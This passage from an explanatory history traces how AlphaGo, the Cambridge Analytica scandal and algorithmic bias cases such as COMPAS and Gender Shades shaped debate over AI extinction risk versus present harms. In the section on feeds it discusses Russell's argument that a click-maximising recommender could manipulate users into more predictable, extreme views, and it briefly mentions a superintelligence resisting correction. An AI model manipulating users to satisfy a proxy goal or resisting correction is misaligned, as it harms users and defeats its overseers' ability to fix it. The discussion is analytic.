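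Researchers disagree about how far the companies shaped this tone. Bory (2019), in *Deep new*, compared newspapers, magazines, broadcasts and documentaries about Deep Blue and AlphaGo. He found that IBM and the media had presented the 1997 chess match as a struggle between humanity and an obscure machine, whereas DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as a partner from which people could learn. Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, objected that much of the coverage still set man against machine. Both could be right, if DeepMind promoted cooperation while reporters kept the contest because it made a better story. In any case, a sporting contest is a mild kind of conflict, since the loser comes to no harm.

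Researchers compared the Chinese and American press by counting how articles framed AlphaGo and closely reading how journalists wrote about humans and machines. They found that the Chinese press was more likely to present AlphaGo as non-threatening, which complicates the idea that Asia was alarmed and the West was calm. They attributed this difference in coverage to culture and to the two countries' different understandings of Go.

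This result is only a comparison, so most American articles could have been calm too. But it suggests that the alarm of March 2016 was more South Korean than Asian, which makes sense because the defeated champion was South Korean. Government control may also explain the Chinese press's milder tone, given how the authorities handled the match in Wuzhen. Still, at least some Chinese players seem to have changed their minds for reasons other than censorship. In MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*, a Go teacher said that he had feared for the game after Lee's defeat, but that after Ke's he was thinking about how AI could help his pupils.

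### Why the match did not revive fear of extinction

AlphaGo hurt nobody. DeepMind gave the $1 million prize to charity, and Fan Hui said that playing the program had made him better at Go. Lee Sedol came closest to being harmed, and when he retired in 2019 he described AI as "an entity that cannot be defeated". Other players made use of the technology. Minocher studied more than 800 posts from an online Go forum between 2016 and 2020 and described how the community, which had no access to AlphaGo, created an alternative called Leela Zero.

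AlphaGo was also plainly narrow. Like the machines Bostrom had described, it planned better than its makers could and had no goal except to win, in its case at Go. But it could only choose points on a board, so it could not gather resources or stop anyone from switching it off. A writer for OUPblog later argued similarly that skill at board games does not help a computer decide whether someone should accept a job offer.

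How people told the story probably mattered as much. If the danger is that another country will get ahead, the obvious remedy is to build AI faster, and the South Korean and Chinese governments both reached that conclusion. Someone worried about extinction might want almost the opposite. Kai-Fu Lee found the match in Wuzhen frightening, but he wrote that he feared mass unemployment and social turmoil, not the killer robots that prominent technologists had warned about.

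No survey measured fear of extinction just before and just after the match, so the match may have had a brief effect that nobody recorded. A British poll published that same week found that 36% of people feared AI would destroy humanity and 60% feared it would take jobs. (This may be the poll behind the "one in three" headline that Fast and Horvitz dated to 2015.) Because of its timing, the poll can't show how the match affected opinion.

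### Shorter forecasts among experts

Silver and colleagues noted that experts had thought a win over a professional player was at least a decade away. Some specialists worried that if experts had been so wrong about Go, they could also be wrong about AGI, and Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars depended on AGI being very distant.

Stuart Russell was struck by how little of AlphaGo was new. Researchers had expected that a strong Go program would need to break the board into parts and analyse each one, as people do, but DeepMind had combined methods that were mostly decades old and run them on far more computing power. Russell told Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, that existing techniques "may be more powerful than we thought" and that he was glad the score wasn't 5–0. Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thought fewer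 breakthroughs might remain before general AI than people had believed.

Their reasoning is sound, but both had been concerned about advanced AI before the match, and two interviews cannot show that experts in general shortened their forecasts. The win was also surprising partly because few people could have predicted when a company as rich as Google would spend heavily on Go. And Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which allowed AlphaGo to practise against itself millions of times, whereas most human work offers nothing similar.

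Even in her article for the Future of Life Institute, a week after the match, Conn told readers that AI researchers did not expect AlphaGo to soon lead to humanity's destruction, then discussed jobs. She quoted the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who said that stirring up fear about future AI made people miss "all the things that are happening today", such as biased systems and threats to privacy.

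## Misinformation, Cambridge Analytica and the backlash against technology companies

Eight months after the match in Seoul, Donald Trump won the US presidential election, and reporters began to ask how much Facebook, Google and Twitter had contributed to the result. Their questions grew into the techlash, a public and political backlash against large technology companies. The techlash drew attention to harms from software already in use, as Elish had wanted. It is the most obvious concern that could have drawn attention away from the risk of extinction.

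### From fake news to a whistleblower

The first complaint was about fake news, which then mostly meant invented stories made to look like journalism. They spread well on Facebook because its feed algorithm favoured posts that people were likely to click on and share. Within days of the election, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said it was crazy to think such stories had influenced the vote.

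Google came under suspicion too. That December Carole Cadwalladr, a feature writer at the British Sunday newspaper The Observer, described typing "are jews" into its search box. One of the top suggested completions was "evil", and the third result was a neo-Nazi website. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Investigator* (2019), a profile of Cadwalladr, describes the article as an early one in her series on how social media and search companies had neglected their responsibilities.

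In 2017 Facebook disclosed that people in Russia had used fake American accounts to buy political advertisements. In February 2018 Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference, indicted 13 Russians over a social media campaign aimed at American voters.

The largest scandal broke a month later. The Observer reported that Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that had worked for Trump's campaign, had harvested millions of Facebook profiles to target voters. Its source was Christopher Wylie, a former data consultant for the firm. Cadwalladr had spent a year persuading him to go public. The New York Times and Channel 4, a British broadcaster, published the story at the same time.

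### How one app collected millions of profiles

The scheme started from research at the University of Cambridge showing that a person's "likes" of public Facebook pages could predict their scores on a standard personality test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, gave an example in its complaint *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019): liking pages about the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days*, George W. Bush and hip-hop could indicate a conservative and conventional personality.

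Cambridge Analytica wanted scores like these for American voters so it could offer political clients advertising tailored to each voter. It made a deal with Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge psychologist who already had a Facebook app. At the time, Facebook let an app collect data from its users and also from their friends, who might never have heard of the app, unless those friends had changed their privacy settings. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end access to friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year, so Kogan could still collect data that a new app could not.

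That summer a survey company recruited Americans and paid them a few dollars each to answer questions and connect their Facebook accounts. Half of the participants refused at first to connect. Kogan and the firm then added a promise that the app would not download names or any other identifiable information. But the app collected each user's Facebook ID, a permanent number that leads to the person's profile.

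Kogan used the participants' answers and likes to train a program that could estimate personality from likes alone. The program could then score the participants' friends, who had answered no questions, although it generally needed at least ten likes for a reliable estimate. Kogan and the firm then matched the scores with voter records by name, date of birth and location, which linked them to named voters and their addresses.

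About 250,000 to 270,000 Americans used the app, and through them Cambridge Analytica collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. At least 30 million of the people affected were identifiable Americans. The firm filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint, so the FTC decided the case on undisputed facts.

### What the firm could do with the data

News reports described psychological warfare against voters, and Cambridge Analytica encouraged the idea in its marketing, claiming to hold "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults. Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data to find out what the firm had done. In an October letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) concluded that the firm had probably exaggerated its claim about the data it held.

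Cambridge Analytica's methods were ordinary for data science. Its staff downloaded free machine-learning software and tried standard models to see which predicted best. The regulator found no proprietary technology. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some employees doubted the predictions and worried about what the firm's leaders were telling the public.

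The ICO suspected that some of the data had been used in advertising for the 2016 presidential election, but could not establish which data was used in which part of the campaign. It also concluded that the firm could not have used Kogan's data in Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, because it covered American voters. Byline Times (2020) complained that newspapers then misreported the letter, which was limited in scope, as clearing everyone involved in the referendum of wrongdoing.

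Two accusations against Cambridge Analytica were conflated in 2018. There is strong evidence that the firm obtained millions of people's data by deception, but much weaker evidence that it could steer an election by profiling people's personalities, and some of that came from its own sales pitch. An account of the firm's methods cannot show how many votes its advertisements changed.

### A company as the villain

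The Cambridge Analytica story concerned a danger from people who were already in business, whereas Bostrom had warned about a machine that nobody had built and whose makers might have good intentions. The story also gave reporters the material that extinction risk had lacked since 2014.

The Cambridge Analytica story had documents, a whistleblower and tens of millions of victims. ZNetwork's *50 million Facebook profiles harvested for Cambridge Analytica*, a repost of The Observer's story, lists emails, invoices, contracts and bank transfers among the evidence from Wylie, the whistleblower. Facebook kept him in the news by suspending his accounts, as Meyer (2018) reported in *Why Facebook Suspended the Accounts of the Cambridge Analytica Whistleblower*. Any Facebook user could wonder whether they were among the victims. Freddy Gray, a sceptic writing in The Spectator, complained that the characters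 seemed to come from a film. The story led to a television drama and a Netflix documentary, and Denham (2020), in *Elizabeth Denham on the conclusion of the ICO’s investigation*, recalled the use of personal data becoming a "dinner table topic".

Earlier reporting on Cambridge Analytica had not had this effect. Journalists first reported the firm's use of Facebook data in December 2015, and Facebook demanded that the firm delete it, but few readers noticed. Longer articles in early 2017 drew more attention, but a senior Facebook employee in Europe told the Columbia Journalism Review that she had not known the firm's name until the spring of 2018. By then, a named insider had come forward with a dossier, and three large news organisations were publishing together.

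A week later Cadwalladr published an interview with a whistleblower, a former campaign volunteer who said that Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the European Union, had broken spending limits. But the story drew little attention, largely because other British media declined to cover it.

Politicians could also act on these concerns. Zuckerberg testified before both houses of the US Congress in April 2018. On 25 May the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, giving people more control over their data and allowing fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. The EU had adopted the law in April 2016, before the techlash, but the scandal made this technical subject front-page news just before the law took effect. In July 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

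A British parliamentary committee spent 18 months investigating disinformation. It heard from 73 witnesses, asked more than 4,350 questions, and obtained and published court documents about Facebook from an American lawsuit, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Facebook seems willing neither to be regulated nor scrutinised* (2019). The committee's final report, *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2019), said companies like Facebook were behaving like "digital gangsters", a phrase that Nieman Lab (2019) put at the top of its story.

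Public approval of technology companies fell during these years:

| Survey of Americans | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: technology companies have a positive effect on the country | 71% | 50% |
| Pew: they have a negative effect | 17% | 33% |
| Gallup: positive view of the internet industry | 60% | 43% |
| Gallup: negative view | 16% | 30% |

The first two rows come from Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact*, which found similar falls among Democrats and Republicans. The other two come from Gallup and Knight Foundation's *Techlash?*, published in 2020. Both comparisons use only the first and last years, so they cannot show how much of the fall followed Cambridge Analytica. Mercatus Center's *Amidst "Techlash," Many Americans Still View Technology Industry in a Positive Light* noted that approval of churches, colleges and the media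 had fallen too. This wider fall accounts for some of the decline for technology companies but probably not most of it, since their approval fell by 21 points in four years, while approval of churches fell by 7 in two.

Gallup and the Knight Foundation also asked how concerned people were about eight issues related to technology and media companies. Misinformation came first, with 74% very concerned, followed by the privacy of personal data with 68%. Workers losing their jobs to technology and AI came last, with 30%. The strongest worries on the list were about what companies were already doing. The list did not include losing control of AI, so the survey cannot show where extinction would have ranked.

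### Did the techlash crowd out extinction?

Crowding out could happen in a newsroom or in a reader's mind. A newspaper has only so many technology reporters, and one who is covering Facebook's hearings has less time for superintelligence. People may also have a limited capacity for worry, so that those who become more afraid of one threat become less afraid of others. Psychologists call this idea the finite pool of worry.

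The rival view is that worry about one danger makes people more likely to worry about others, so the techlash should have made extinction risk more credible. Someone who learns that Facebook did not foresee what people would do with its data may find it easier to believe that an AI company could lose control of a far more capable system.

Climate researchers have tested these ideas most thoroughly, because the COVID-19 pandemic gave people something else to worry about. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. Respondents considered climate change just as serious as before on three of four measures, and only very slightly less serious on the fourth. More of them named climate change than COVID-19 as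 the bigger threat to the world's future. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half.

Americans showed the same loss of attention on Facebook. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted every link that American users shared. Links about climate change fell from 0.25% of the daily total before late March 2020 to 0.05% over the following months. The absolute number of climate links also fell, so the drop was not just a result of people sharing more links on other subjects. Sharing of climate links recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

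In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues measured attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As COVID-19 took up more attention, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. They concluded that attention to threats may well be finite, but found little evidence that worry is.

The studies do not all agree. In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, Smirnov and Hsieh found that Twitter users discussed climate change less when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, which they took as support for a finite pool of worry. But tweets measure attention better than worry, so their result also fits Sisco and colleagues' conclusion. Some earlier studies did find that economic recessions reduced concern about the climate. By contrast, *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025)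 reported a survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in which about 56% of those who said the war had completely changed their lives were highly concerned about climate-related weather, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. The survey was done only once, during the war, so the more affected group may have worried more even before it.

If AI followed the same pattern as climate change, the techlash would have made people read and talk less about extinction without making them think it less likely. That would fit Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, which suggested that people gave the danger little attention even though a sizeable minority believed in it.

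The comparison is imperfect. Cambridge Analytica should have displaced less than the pandemic did, because it caused nothing comparable to the closure of schools and workplaces. But Evensen and colleagues suspected that climate change had become a permanent worry for many people, which would make it hard to displace. Extinction from AI had been in the news for only about two years when the techlash began, and few people had a settled opinion about it, so it may have been much easier to forget.

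Crépel and Cardon found that the number of stories about the future of AI stayed steady, which gives little support to the claim that the techlash reduced this coverage. The techlash may still have taken up space that stories about extinction would otherwise have gained as AI coverage grew.

### Tests in the opposite direction

Most direct research on crowding out among AI concerns examines whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Critics had long suspected that it did. Experts interviewed before ChatGPT's release for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* still regarded superintelligence as one of the dominant stories about AI and thought it might distract the public from more pressing issues.

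*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which remained higher than concern about catastrophe.

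The details were mixed. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which looks like crowding out. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In the first, the same kind of headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, which is consistent with the rival view, but that effect was weaker in the third. The experiments also tested the effect of reading five headlines once, which is very different from following a scandal for two years.

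In late 2023, after extinction had returned to the news, an AI governance researcher looked for signs in real-world data that it was drawing attention away from present harms. He was himself closer to the people worried about extinction. Google searches for prominent critics of present harms, and for their organisations, were about as common as before or more so, and the critics gained Twitter followers faster. Their funding held up as well. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021.

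He also used search data from January 2022 onward to estimate whether interest in existential risk changed interest in other subjects. For most subjects, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. As interest in existential risk rose, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League appeared to rise and searches for copyright appeared to fall.

This is weak evidence of cause and effect, as he acknowledged. His model allowed for general interest in AI but assumed that nothing else influenced attention to both existential risk and the other subjects. A Senate hearing that covered extinction and bias on the same day would break that assumption, and could make the two subjects appear to help each other. Cause and effect are just as hard to separate in the claim that talk of extinction drives investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler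 explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led to more concern about extinction. The funding figures may be slow to show any effect, since foundations may take months to approve a grant and longer to change their priorities.

The techlash raised the opposite question from the one in these studies, which is whether attention to present harms displaced attention to extinction. Even a perfect version of the studies would not settle that, because the effect may differ by direction. A person who has lost a job to a biased hiring program is unlikely to forget it after reading about superintelligence, but someone with a vague fear of superintelligence might well forget it during a scandal about their own data. AI news was also growing so quickly in 2023 that both subjects could gain readers.

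Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on individuals also cannot show what happens to editors, regulators and funders, a limitation raised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Readers may be able to worry about two things at once, while a parliamentary committee has time for only one inquiry.

### Social media feeds and the wrong goal

Some people who worried about extinction saw social media as support for their argument, as Stuart Russell did in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A company may want its feed to show people things they value, but value is hard to measure, so engineers tell the program to maximise clicks. The program learns by trial and error which posts people click on. It can get more clicks by finding out what each user likes, but Russell argued that it can also do so by changing users, because it is easier to pick posts for someone whose tastes have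 become more predictable. He thought that people with more extreme views might be more predictable.

A program can produce that result without any engineer intending it and without understanding politics or people, as long as its goal differs from what its designers wanted and it has enough users to experiment on. Bostrom's hypothetical machine that makes people happy by putting electrodes in their brains has the same fault. But the feed was already running on billions of screens, which answered the complaint that misalignment existed only in thought experiments.

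Russell's reasoning shows what a program that maximises clicks could gain by learning, but not that Facebook's feed made its users more extreme. It is also unclear whose intentions the feed violated. If Facebook wanted people to spend more time looking at advertisements, the program did what its owner wanted and failed only its users. A critic of the company could reasonably call that greed and ask for regulation instead of alignment research.

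Engineers can change a feed's goal or switch it off whenever they like, whereas Bostrom feared that a superintelligence would resist correction. If they leave the feed running, it is probably because it makes money. Russell's example therefore supports the claim that a good goal is hard to specify, but not the claim that the makers would get only one attempt.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI could make other existential risks worse, even if nobody builds an unaligned AGI. For example, a country whose citizens cannot agree on basic facts because of misinformation might respond badly to a pandemic or a nuclear crisis.

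Crépel and Cardon found that newspaper stories about algorithms and stories about autonomous machines used different vocabularies, which suggests that newspapers seldom made either connection. A reader could follow the scandal for two years without learning that some researchers saw Facebook's news feed as a small example of the problem Bostrom had described.

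## Biased algorithms and the argument over which AI harms matter

Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system systematically treats some groups worse or is less accurate for them. Like the Facebook scandal, it involved software already in use, and reporters at some English-language outlets came to mention it more often than any other AI harm. Five cases between 2016 and 2020 made it familiar and intensified a dispute among researchers over whether talk of extinction drew attention away from people AI was already hurting.

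### The COMPAS risk score

Most people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, answer a questionnaire for COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS does not use race as an input. It scores each defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10, and judges can consult the score when deciding whom to release before trial.

In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that the COMPAS risk score was biased against Black defendants. Its article *Machine Bias* compared an 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle with an older white man who had shoplifted and had a previous conviction for armed robbery. COMPAS rated her high risk and him low risk. Two years later he was in prison for another theft, and she had no new charges.

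Two cases chosen for contrast prove little, so the reporters also obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them with later arrests by name and date of birth. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives results for 7,214 people, counting any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, 45% of Black people and 23% of white people had scores of 5 or more (the false positive rates). Among those who were arrested again, 28% of Black people and 48% of white people had scores below 5 (the false negative rates).

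Northpointe replied that the score meant the same thing for everyone. ProPublica's own figures support this. Among defendants who scored 5 or more, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. The rates were even closer at single scores. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants who scored 7 reoffended. Statisticians call such a score well calibrated, because people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group.

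### Why a calibrated score makes unequal errors

Both sides' figures were correct. To see how, suppose a program rates 300 people in each of two groups as high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of those rated high risk reoffend, as do 30% of those rated low risk. But overall, 50% of group A reoffends, compared with 40% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High ratings | 200 | 100 |
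| High-rated people who reoffend | 120 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| Low ratings | 100 | 200 |
| Low-rated people who reoffend | 30 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| False positive rate | 80 of 150 (53%) | 40 of 180 (22%) |
| False negative rate | 30 of 150 (20%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |

In both groups, 40% of the people rated high do not reoffend. Group A has twice as many high ratings, so 80 of its members are wrongly rated high, compared with 40 in group B. Group A also has fewer people who do not reoffend, 150 compared with 180. Someone in group A who will not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to get a high rating as someone in group B who will not reoffend.

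Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no adjustment can remove the conflict. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV is the share of high ratings that prove correct, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group A this gives 1 × 2/3 × 0.8, or 53%, and for group B it gives 2/3 × 2/3 × 0.5, or 22%. If the two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. In the Broward County data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

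In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with any number of levels. Calibrated scores can have the same average for reoffenders in each group, and the same average for non-reoffenders in each group, only if they predict perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to human judges too.

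A court could equalise the false positive rates by using different cut-offs, detaining white defendants at a lower score than Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects of doing so with their own risk model and data on 3,377 Broward County defendants. If judges detained 30% of defendants, equal false positive rates would mean about 7% more violent crime by the people released, and about 14% of those in jail would be there only because of the fairness rule. A single cut-off would avoid both effects, but among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

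Unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment. Chouldechova calculated the effect of a simple policy that gives defendants with high scores a longer penalty. With a ten-month difference and the error rates ProPublica reported, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two months more, on average, than white defendants who would not.

The mathematics does not determine which kind of fairness a court should prefer. It also cannot establish whether the difference in reoffending was real, because the data record arrests rather than all reoffending. If police were more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% would come from policing, and a score that predicted arrests accurately would reproduce that unfairness.

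Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found a mistake in how the reporters applied their two-year limit. They dropped people followed for less than two years if they had no new arrest, but kept those who had been arrested again. This made reoffending look more common than it was. It did not affect the false positive and false negative rates, because each rate is calculated only among people with the same outcome, so ProPublica's main finding still held. The argument was unusual among disputes about AI because anyone with a computer could download the data and find the error.

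### Faces, job applicants and patients

In early 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, published a test of three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. The standard collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (80% in one and 86% in another), so good results on them said little about anyone else. For Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, the answer was a new collection, made from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type. The programs' error rates were:

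| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program was right 94% of the time overall, but darker-skinned women, who made up about a fifth of the collection, accounted for at least 61% of each program's mistakes. The Nordic portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and skin types varied. The pattern remained, and every mistake Microsoft's program made there involved a darker-skinned woman.

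Police want facial recognition to identify people, which is a different task from guessing their sex. In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many identification programs falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

The evidence about Amazon's hiring tool was much thinner. Five people familiar with the project described it to Reuters in October 2018. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reported that the company had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from CVs Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not treating men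 and women alike for technical jobs.

Amazon's recruiting tool looked for applicants who resembled past ones. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" or named certain women's colleges, though no engineer had told it to prefer men. The American Civil Liberties Union's commentary *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* argued that a tool built this way is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a version of the Reuters story, reported that the tool's results were also almost random when Amazon shut the project down. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, and nobody published its error rates or identified a woman who had lost a job because of it. The story still became a standard example of algorithmic bias, probably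 because it was easy to retell.

A study of a health-care algorithm a year later had far better data. American hospitals used such algorithms to score patients and choose which ones got extra help, such as more attention from nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published in Science in October 2019 by Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues, examined the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. Among patients whose scores were high enough to qualify automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, which meant Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

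The program's designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but they trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Black patients' care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the program rated them as healthier. Its cost predictions were well calibrated, so it would have met the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified from about 18% to 47%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that also predicted health, which removed most of the bias.

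### Limits on police facial recognition

San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in May 2019, but the large suppliers did not limit sales until after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis on 25 May 2020. Within three weeks, during nationwide protests, IBM left the facial recognition business, Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its software, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it. In June, news outlets also reported that Detroit police had arrested a Black man, Robert Williams, for a theft he did not commit after a program wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph with security footage.

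The timing suggests that the protests mattered more than any error rate, but two years of research had given protesters and city councils a specific demand to make and companies a reason they could state publicly. The limits were also narrow, since police could still buy facial recognition from specialist firms such as Clearview AI.

### What counted as an AI harm

Like the Cambridge Analytica story, most of the bias cases had victims. Some victims, such as Williams and the teenager in Florida, had names and photographs, and researchers could count even the anonymous ones. When the three companies in *Gender Shades* released new versions of their programs, Buolamwini and a colleague, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, could test them again and show that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen sharply.

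Campaigners could also rely on existing law. American employers have been liable for racial and sex discrimination since the Civil Rights Act of 1964, in some cases for using a neutral-looking test that screens out one group without good reason. A lawyer could apply that rule to a hiring program without a new law about AI.

This definition of harm favours damage that has already happened to people who can be counted. It works badly for gradual effects, such as the erosion of privacy, and it leaves out extinction, since nobody could measure that afterwards. Someone who learned about AI harm from COMPAS and *Gender Shades* could reasonably have wondered whether Bostrom's scenario counted as a harm or was only speculation.

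### The charge of distraction

Some researchers thought such stories were themselves harmful. Baum (2016), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence worries "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". In October 2016, she and the law professor Ryan Calo made the case at length in Nature, after helping to organise a series of White House workshops on AI.

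Crawford and Calo (2016) cited ProPublica's findings in *There is a blind spot in AI research* and argued that hospitals, courts, lenders and employers had started using AI even though researchers had no agreed way to assess its lasting effects on people. In their view, thought experiments had dominated public debate, and the most discussed was the possibility that an intelligent machine would rule or destroy humanity. They also argued that debating whom a driverless car should kill in an unavoidable crash drew attention away from whether governments should spend the money on public transport instead.

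They proposed studying each AI system together with the institution that uses it. Their best example was a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in general but recommended sending asthma patients home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in its records as people who had needed further care. Someone who knew the hospital's rules would have had a good chance of catching this error, which was easy to miss by examining only the program.

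The article makes a strong case that deployed systems needed more study, but offers much weaker evidence that fear of superintelligence caused their neglect. Crawford and Calo did not count grants, researchers or publications, and a shortage of money or of access to company software could have had the same effect. Hoes and Gilardi's later experiments do not resolve the question, because they tested ordinary readers, while Crawford and Calo were mainly concerned with researchers and funders.

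Critics also suspected that talk about the distant future suited technology companies. Crawford and Calo complained that corporations were relatively free to try out AI systems on the public. A company in that position may lose a great deal if a panel discusses its current products rather than machines that do not yet exist. That gives companies a motive to encourage discussion of future machines, but it doesn't show that they did so, or that the danger from them is imaginary.

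People who worried more about existential risk could answer that a 1% chance of killing 7.5 billion people is equivalent, on average, to 75 million deaths, more than any biased program could plausibly cause. But that conclusion depends entirely on the 1%, for which nobody had good evidence. Critics could object that this reasoning lets a large enough imagined disaster outrank every real one.

### Near-term and long-term

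By the end of the decade, researchers commonly called the two sides "near-term" and "long-term", and several tried to reconcile them. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the division a mistake. They argued that people worried about the long term had reason to care about decisions on current AI, including which research to fund and which rules to adopt, because those decisions could affect what happens when the technology is far more powerful. They also thought that researchers working on privacy or bias could learn from the other side's experience of forecasting and contingency planning.

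In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term", which they thought combined four separate choices. Researchers choose whether to study current or far more advanced AI systems, whether to study immediate or distant effects, how much uncertainty to accept, and whether to give priority to the most extreme outcomes.

Separating these choices reveals neglected subjects, such as the long-term effects of current systems. A biased program in use today, for example, could entrench an inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own work in this area and argued that the usual division had led researchers to overlook it.

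The labels also caused people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had attacked Bostrom's view by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out in reply that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the actual disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Doubt that anyone could was also the stronger part of Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars.

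The bias cases support the view that the two subjects overlap. The hospital program used low medical costs as a measure of health, and Amazon's tool used resemblance to past applicants as a measure of talent. Each did what its training rewarded instead of what its makers wanted, which is a small-scale alignment failure. But as with the social media feeds in Russell's example, engineers could correct or abandon both programs once someone noticed the problem.

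Even with better definitions, a foundation with one grant to give would still have to choose between funding audits of hiring software and research on how to control a superintelligence. Most of these attempts to reconcile the two sides also came from Oxford and Cambridge institutes with strong ties to long-term research, including Bostrom's own, where Prunkl worked. A critic of that research might well have seen an invitation to cooperate as a request to lend it credibility.

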